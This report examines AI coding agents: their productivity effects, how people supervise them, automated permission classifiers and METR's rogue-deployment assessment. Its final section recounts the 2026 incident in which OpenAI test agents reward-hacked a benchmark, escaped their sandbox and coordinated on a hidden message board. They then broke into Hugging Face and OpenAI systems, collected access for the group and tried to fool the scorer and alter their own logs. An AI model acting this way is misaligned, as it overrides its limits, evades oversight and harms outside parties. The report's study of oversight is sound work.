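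A public target also gives engineers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. Pull requests that added features doubled, while those that fixed bugs rose to 2.6 times their earlier level. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from AI-written code. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

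Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated gain was 12% and not clearly different from zero. This fits METR's result for mature projects. The company had no limits on AI spending and its management pushed strongly for AI use, so He and colleagues think its gains are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Reviewers had to deal with the extra code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. AI took over much of the work:

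| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. But the reversal rate doesn't measure security flaws that nobody has noticed, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

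### How much of the extra code reaches users

A company can double its pull requests without delivering twice as much to its customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They combined public activity with internal records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to find out when each developer adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a job on their own.

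Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because current developers who show no sign of using AI may be using it privately. People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its effect. To limit this, the researchers required the matched developer to have been active on the equivalent date and to have done a similar amount of work in the previous 12 weeks.

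The estimated effects of adopting all three kinds of tool shrink at each step towards a finished product:

| Measure | Level relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for use) | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Lines of code increased 17-fold, which mainly shows that they are a poor measure of productivity.

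Demirer and colleagues then looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The data don't show whether these apps are poor or people need more time to discover them.

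The main weakness is again that developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Matching on past activity can't fully correct for people who adopt an agent because they are about to write more code. The study also can't measure quality directly, and it omits software that companies build for internal use or sell to other companies.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, fill part of that gap with data from 718 firms, comparing those that had adopted AI coding tools with those that adopted later or not at all. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. To measure finished work, they counted the tickets that teams close once a piece of work is in use, and found no statistically significant increase. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Larger tickets could hide real gains, but Chen and Stratton estimated how long each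 ticket should take and found no sign that tickets had grown. A closed ticket is still weak evidence that anyone needed the work, and dating adoption by firm mixes heavy users with engineers who rarely open the tool.

That mixing partly explains the smaller increase in code. Firms may also differ in how they review code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed most pull requests. In Chen and Stratton's sample, AI agents left 23.3% of review comments, so people still did most of the reviewing, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. After firms adopted agents, pull requests took 49% longer to merge, and the share on which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled.

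### Why gains shrink between a task and a finished product

Writing code is only part of making software. If coding takes a fraction f of the work on a project and AI makes it k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If coding is 30% of the work on a project and becomes three times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 1.25 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the speedup would be only 1.43 times. If checking the AI's code adds work equal to 10% of the original project, the speedup falls from 1.25 to 1.11. A developer's report of coding three times as fast can therefore be accurate even if the company's projects finish only slightly earlier.

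Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of only 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so extra code is a poor substitute for more review or testing. If half of all the work became free, output could rise to at most 2.5 times its present level, according to the formula given earlier. This limit is approximate because Demirer and colleagues apply the elasticity separately at each stage of production.

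Code review limits output most directly when reviewers are already busy. For example, if a team can properly check 50 changes a week and agents raise the number it receives from 45 to 60, the team merges only 50. A 33% increase in submitted changes then produces an 11% increase in merged changes, and the queue grows by ten every week. The company has to find more reviewers, let AI review the code, or accept less careful checks.

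Surveys suggest that this pressure is widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Using AI as a reviewer doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that almost every developer surveyed had some experience of AI in review, and that 89% did the extra work of checking whether AI comments on the requests they were reviewing were valid. Developers who used AI for review still had difficulty with the volume. However, interviews suggest that high volume leads people to adopt AI review, which would make the tools look less effective than they are.

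Integration takes time too. Two changes can each pass their tests and still fail when combined, and a company has to test the combined program with its databases and other systems before releasing it. Old code, where He and colleagues found little gain, tends to have more connections to other systems. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) summarises Google's 2025 DORA study of software teams, which associated greater use of AI with faster but less stable delivery. That association doesn't establish that AI caused the instability.

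Agents could shorten review and integration as they improve, but they don't control demand for software. People don't install twice as many apps just because developers can write them twice as fast, and a bank may want only a limited number of new features. When demand is limited, faster work leads to lower costs or fewer staff instead of more software.

### Customer service

A customer service conversation has fewer stages than a software project, so answering faster can directly increase the amount of work completed. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers at a company that gave an AI assistant to some workers before others. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour than those who didn't yet have it. The least experienced gained most, while the best workers became slightly faster but gave slightly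 worse answers. An earlier version of this study supplied the 14% saving in Acemoglu's calculation. The assistant only suggested replies, so the result doesn't show what happens when AI handles the conversation alone.

In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality and that the company was recruiting people again. Klarna kept the assistant for routine questions. Both accounts come from the company, but the case shows that AI can handle a large number of chats while the service gets worse.

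### Young workers in exposed jobs

If agents let companies do the same work with fewer people, beginners may be affected first, because a firm can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

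One explanation is that AI can do much of the work companies used to give beginners, such as small bug fixes and routine questions, but lacks the experience of older staff. But in the customer service study, AI helped beginners most, which could make them more attractive to hire. At the company that He and colleagues studied, junior and senior engineers had similar gains.

Another explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. A change in American tax law that year also made software development more expensive by requiring companies to deduct its cost over several years. Comparing workers of different ages within the same firm removes shocks that affect all its staff equally, but not the firm's tendency to cut junior hiring first in any downturn. Managers may also have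 stopped hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. AI would then have caused the gap even if it hasn't yet made anyone more productive.

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted coding agents, and their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. This is consistent with the gap among young workers. If 22-to-25-year-olds were 10% of a firm's staff and their number fell by 19%, total employment would fall by only 1.9%. The estimate for engineers alone is less precise and doesn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

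A long pause in junior hiring, whatever its cause, would eventually affect code review too, because the experienced engineers who check agents' work today started as juniors.

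## How people supervise agents in everyday use

People who work with coding agents every day tend to stop approving each action and instead let the agent run until something looks wrong. Anthropic documented this change in a February 2026 study of agent autonomy covering millions of interactions with its models. The study recorded what users did but not what they noticed, so it does not show whether they were supervising more efficiently or just less.

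### How long agents run without a person

Anthropic used data from Claude Code, its own product, and from the public interface (the API) through which other companies' agents reach its models. It could follow each Claude Code session from start to finish, but it can't reliably link one API request to the next. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. It then had Claude estimate how risky each action was and whether a person was involved.

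Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models don't fully explain the increase. Users may also have learned to trust the agent and given it more ambitious work.

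After mid-January the figure fell somewhat, to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests that the mix of sessions changed as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from the holidays switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Holiday projects may also explain part of the earlier rise. Elapsed time is also only a rough measure of independence, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and a slow computer makes any job take longer.

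Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude did the grading here too. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could already work with more autonomy than users give them. If so, changes in users' habits or settings could increase autonomy quickly, even without a new model.

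### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. People who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while those who let the agent work without approval step in when it goes wrong. The agent also pauses on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these questions may be unnecessary and that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

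The same figures could mean that supervision is weakening. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The interruption rate is measured per turn, and a turn can contain any number of actions. If a new user's turns average five actions and an experienced user's average 15, interruptions fall from 1 to 0.6 per 100 actions, even though the rate per turn nearly doubles.

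People most often interrupted an agent to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Most of these interruptions were made to get a better result rather than to watch for harm.

Experience may not explain the change in people's behaviour. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such enthusiastic users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

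On the API, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, which are the hardest to check. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to the larger number of steps people would have to approve in complex tasks.

### How much damage the actions could do

Most of the actions in the sample were low-risk. About 80% of all actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% were actions that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test a change before using it and restore the earlier version.

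In a sample of nearly a million, 0.8% is still about 8,000 irreversible actions. The share of jobs that include one could be much higher, because the sample counts actions rather than jobs. If an agent edits files 200 times and then emails a customer on every job, only about 0.5% of its actions are irreversible, but every job includes one. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes that many of the riskiest were security tests. Its checks showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true level of oversight is probably lower than these figures suggest. However, people may review some work later, outside the data Anthropic can see.

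Anthropic studied its own product and used its own model to classify private data that outsiders can't easily examine. It recommends that governments not require human approval of every action, and such a rule would make its product less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell agents, oppose constant approval for similar reasons, so the recommendation has support beyond Anthropic. But the study can't show that monitoring works, because it didn't measure how many serious mistakes users caught.

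### The limit on attention

One person can supervise only so many agents. If n agents each take a consequential actions an hour and a person needs s seconds to review each one, the review time needed per hour is

n × a × s / 3,600 hours

If 20 agents each take 30 actions an hour and each action takes 20 seconds to review, every hour of agent activity requires 12,000 seconds, or about 3.3 hours, of review. One full-time reviewer could check 180 of the 600 actions properly or spend six seconds on each. Reviewing all of them properly would take at least four people, not counting breaks.

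In twenty seconds, a person can recognise a command that deletes a database, but can't work out whether a change to a payment system is correct. Faster models make this problem worse because they take more actions per hour. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight reaching its limit before people can intervene as one of the failures of concern. Something similar had already happened at the software company that tripled its pull requests, where people reviewed a smaller share of them than before.

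### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Even when people have time to read every request, they may stop doing so. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering the same kind of prompt repeatedly, and it can lead a user to approve a command without reading it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. A user with this bias may read the command, have doubts and approve it anyway because the agent proposed it.

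Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that people were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they do engage with decisions about the direction of the work, although some of those rejections must reflect preferences rather than mistakes in the plan.

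To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor recorded the answer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

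The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, and the low starting point suggests that many people weren't reading closely even when they were fresh. However, the testers were using an environment set up for the study, with none of their own work at risk. People working on their employer's live database might be more careful, though regular use could also make them less careful as approving becomes a habit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

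*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. The paper builds on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. A programmer who no longer writes code loses track of how the program works and later finds it harder to recognise a bad change. Programmers then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

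They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve their work. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training rewards those qualities, and the next model's work becomes harder to scrutinise. This could happen without anyone intending it.

The evidence for these mechanisms varies. The experiment with testers provides evidence of approval fatigue. Much of the evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation and from people using chatbots, including an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Mitchell and her co-authors present the training loop as a risk that researchers have not observed in deployed agents. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search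 engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

### When checking becomes the scarce part of production

In Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the shortage of human attention limits the whole economy. Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation becomes cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Verification depends on human time, and its cost is

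c = w × t / S

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time it takes for a mistake to reveal itself, and S is the checker's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. Experienced checkers can often predict the outcome without waiting, but they also charge more. If twice the experience triples the wage, each check costs 1.5 times as much.

A firm automates a task if an agent costs less than a worker, and verifies the result if checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend on safety. This gives four possibilities:

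| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation is cheap** | Agents work and people verify the results | Firms are tempted to use agents without verification |
| **Automation is expensive** | People work and others can verify the results | People work and nobody can readily verify the results |

Catalini and colleagues expect the top right group to grow, because the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of verification. A firm in that position keeps the savings, while its customers and the public bear part of the cost of mistakes. Measured output would look high even if some of it were worthless or harmful. In the extreme case, which they call a "Hollow Economy", people would also lose control over much of production, as in gradual disempowerment.

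The supply of competent checkers could shrink at the same time. In the model, people gain expertise through education and practice, and lose it over time if they don't renew it. Suppose education and practice matter equally, so that new expertise is proportional to the square root of their product. If agents take over three quarters of the routine work on which beginners practise, and education stays the same, new expertise falls by half. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They add that experts who correct agents produce training data that helps to automate the experts' own work.

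Lower employment of young people in exposed jobs is consistent with this prediction, but its cause is still disputed. Beginners could also practise on simulated problems, as Catalini and colleagues recommend, and AI could make this practice cheaper. A junior engineer might spend a morning looking for faults an instructor planted in a program, instead of waiting months to encounter the same faults at work.

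The paper presents a theoretical model, so it doesn't establish how quickly the gap is widening. Its result depends heavily on the assumption that people do the checking. If AI systems can check reliably, verification also gets cheaper as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues consider that possibility but warn that AI checking may create false confidence, because the checker can miss the same errors as the agent it checks.

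Suppose an agent makes ten serious mistakes and a checker misses 10% of mistakes. On average, one gets through. But if the checker shares the agent's blind spot for five of the ten, it misses all five and 10% of the rest, so an average of 5.5 get through. A company that tested the checker only on mistakes outside that blind spot would still believe it caught 90%.

### Automated review in place of approval

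Claude Code's automatic classifier is an AI checker of this kind. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced it as a preview in March 2026, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August. The February study therefore describes supervision when manual approval was still the default. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps.

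The classifier, itself a Claude model, receives the user's messages and the action but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to justify a dangerous step. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the software returns to manual approval.

In the experiment with testers, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. This is strong evidence for automated review of obvious dangers, at least compared with the way most people use permission prompts.

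The classifier is less reliable in subtler cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Users know best what they meant, so asking them at that point is more useful than dozens of prompts about harmless commands. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic considers it a clear improvement on having no checks but not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

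Results from real use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose the mode themselves, perhaps because of the kind of work they were doing, and a model graded the harm. In a separate two-week trial, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

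The alternative to automated review is often no supervision at all. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, the blogger thezvi says automated review is much safer than running without prompts, though not entirely safe, and points out that many people had been clicking yes without much thought. Automated review also benefits Anthropic commercially, because agents that don't wait for approval can work longer. At business customers that adopted it, people using it completed about 25% more pull requests, although heavier users may have been more likely to switch.

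### Sampling and narrow permissions

Catalini and colleagues think that sampling is unavoidable once agents produce more work than experts can read. If an auditor checks a random share q of actions and m of them are harmful in a way the auditor would recognise, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^m

An auditor who checks a random 5% of an agent's actions has a 92% chance of finding a fault that occurs 50 times, but only a 5% chance of finding one that occurs once. Sampling is therefore useful for catching an agent that regularly miscalculates refunds, but it offers little protection against a single disastrous action, such as deleting a company's records. The auditor would usually find such an action only after the damage was done.

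Narrow permissions can prevent disastrous actions and reduce how much people have to review. If permissions and automatic checks settle 90% of the 600 hourly actions in the earlier example, 60 remain. Reviewing those takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, and one reviewer could spend up to a minute on each within the hour. This works only if the remaining 10% includes the actions that matter.

Anthropic describes isolating an agent from the rest of the computer as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability and some tasks need access to outside systems. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can restrict its own agents but has less control once those agents deal with agents from other organisations. For example, an invoice agent that cannot add suppliers could still receive false information from a supplier's agent.

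Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks, limited permissions and reviewing related actions in batches, but they disagree that better tools will be enough, because someone still has to understand the work when the tools fail. They want companies to have staff regularly do the work without AI, rotate reviewers before they tire, and stop people from approving output that they benefit from. A company could also plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many its reviewers catch, which Anthropic's study couldn't measure. Employees might reasonably object, since managers could use the results to judge their performance.

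## Agents inside AI companies: METR's risk assessment and the Hugging Face breach

AI companies use their most capable agents internally, where outsiders can seldom check how well anyone supervises them. In early 2026, four companies let METR check. It concluded that their agents could plausibly start running without permission, but couldn't continue once a company tried to stop them. Four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not find out for more than a week.

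### What METR could see

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The companies also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly it was improving. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, because a check tied to a product launch could come too late to prevent harm inside the company.

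Each company decided which of its own secrets METR could publish, but none could veto the report. A company could also withdraw without METR disclosing it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It did both partly because its work depends on good relationships with them. METR stands by its conclusions, but any bias probably favours the companies, and the report doesn't show which of them was safest.

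### Means, motive and opportunity

METR assessed whether agents could start a rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered what harmful actions the agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether they could succeed despite the safeguards (opportunity).

METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of how they used agents. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) reports that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, such as recreating an existing program. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

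METR looked for evidence of motive in incidents it collected from public reports, the companies and its own tests. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything comparably serious to gain long-term power. That is reassuring about the agents' usual aims, but an agent may still gather access and resources if they help it finish a task.

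The models had limited opportunity to cause harm because they could not do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning, which people or software could read. Monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but the systems varied in quality, and testers found ways around some of them.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The finding about large deployments applies to a company that is already looking, so it doesn't establish how long agents might go unnoticed when nobody suspects anything. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

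METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but by early December it did not appear to have published a second report on all four companies. Its more recent work is narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's November study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic had much better access, but it covered only one company and much of its evidence was open to several interpretations.

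*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Its findings support METR's expectation that agents would gain the means for a rogue deployment, but whether one would survive also depends on how quickly companies improve their safeguards.

### The breach and who noticed it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of the agents behind the breach ran on an unreleased research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released.

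OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to training runs in May.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed some of this late in the month |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
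| 8 July | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | OpenAI did not notice |
| 13 July | Began attacking OpenAI's own networks again | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | Continued inside OpenAI | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
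| 19 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, then told Hugging Face and the public |

The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from the blogger Philipp Dubach, who also counts 17,613 recorded actions in the company's report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it and told law enforcement about the intrusion. OpenAI's question on 17 July was an ordinary customer inquiry, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

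Hugging Face therefore ended the intrusion about two days after the agents entered its main systems, while OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were responsible. OpenAI also had about six weeks' warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but the agents soon built another.

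OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so if the total was at least 20,000, no more than about 6% used the board.

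Those 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At 20 seconds each, one person would need 389 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, to read them all, so having people read everything was not a realistic way to catch this attack in time.

### What the agents were trying to do

The first explanation was that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Fortune (2026) gave this account in July and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

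After studying the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. Within hours of the message board's creation, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but many of them reasoned that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

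OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions online. The two accounts partly describe different stages of the reward hacking, since an agent searched another company's service for solutions on 9 July, before the larger effort to fool the scorer reached Hugging Face.

Most of the trouble came from the hardest tasks. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). The agents also had unusually large reasoning budgets and rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

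Many agents joined even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted a go-ahead. Others declined to take part, and a few acted to stop private data from being transferred. Some agents abandoned their own tasks to collect passwords and access for the group. Collecting access for the group is closer to seeking power than the behaviour METR had described in the spring, although the aim was still to pass a test.

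The evidence about motive is limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July, and analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts using AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information. A model's written reasoning may also not fully explain its behaviour. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, the journalist Moody (2026) objects that calling agents rogue treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. His objection is a reason to ask what in the training and the tests led to the behaviour, though it doesn't change what happened to Hugging Face.

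OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had rewarded the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the July tests. METR wants independent researchers to investigate such causes after serious incidents. According to The Decoder, a full investigation could take weeks or months, and researchers would check whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

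### The company's response and the pauses in training

OpenAI locked away the main model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

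OpenAI already had monitors of this kind before July but did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a separate test, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Both results suggest ordinary safeguards would have helped a great deal. But OpenAI was testing its own systems and already knew what had gone wrong, so the results don't show how well the safeguards would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

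OpenAI had stopped using a model internally before. In a July post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI described a model that had deliberately worked around a security check, and explained that such incidents had led it to pause the model's internal deployment and rebuild the safeguards. Immediately after the breach, as OpenAI described in August, it suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. Larger pauses followed:

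| What OpenAI paused | When | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it planned to release | Two weeks after the July breach | Ended in August |
| Its largest planned run of this kind | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved |

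Fortune (2026) reported the first two pauses on 18 August, along with OpenAI's admission that its models had hacked four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the restart date for the largest run. Other companies also slowed down. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

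The September pause began after a research model gained limited internet access on the 20th. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error, but the-geek.ru's Russian-language report *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* says OpenAI could not establish the exact route. If that is right, OpenAI repaired several weaknesses without being sure it had found the one the model used.

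OpenAI's models now train on a stored copy of the web, without direct internet access. Before resuming training, the company had teams of agents attack the new environment. They found previously unknown flaws, but no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from OpenAI's monitors, according to a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that training had resumed three weeks earlier.

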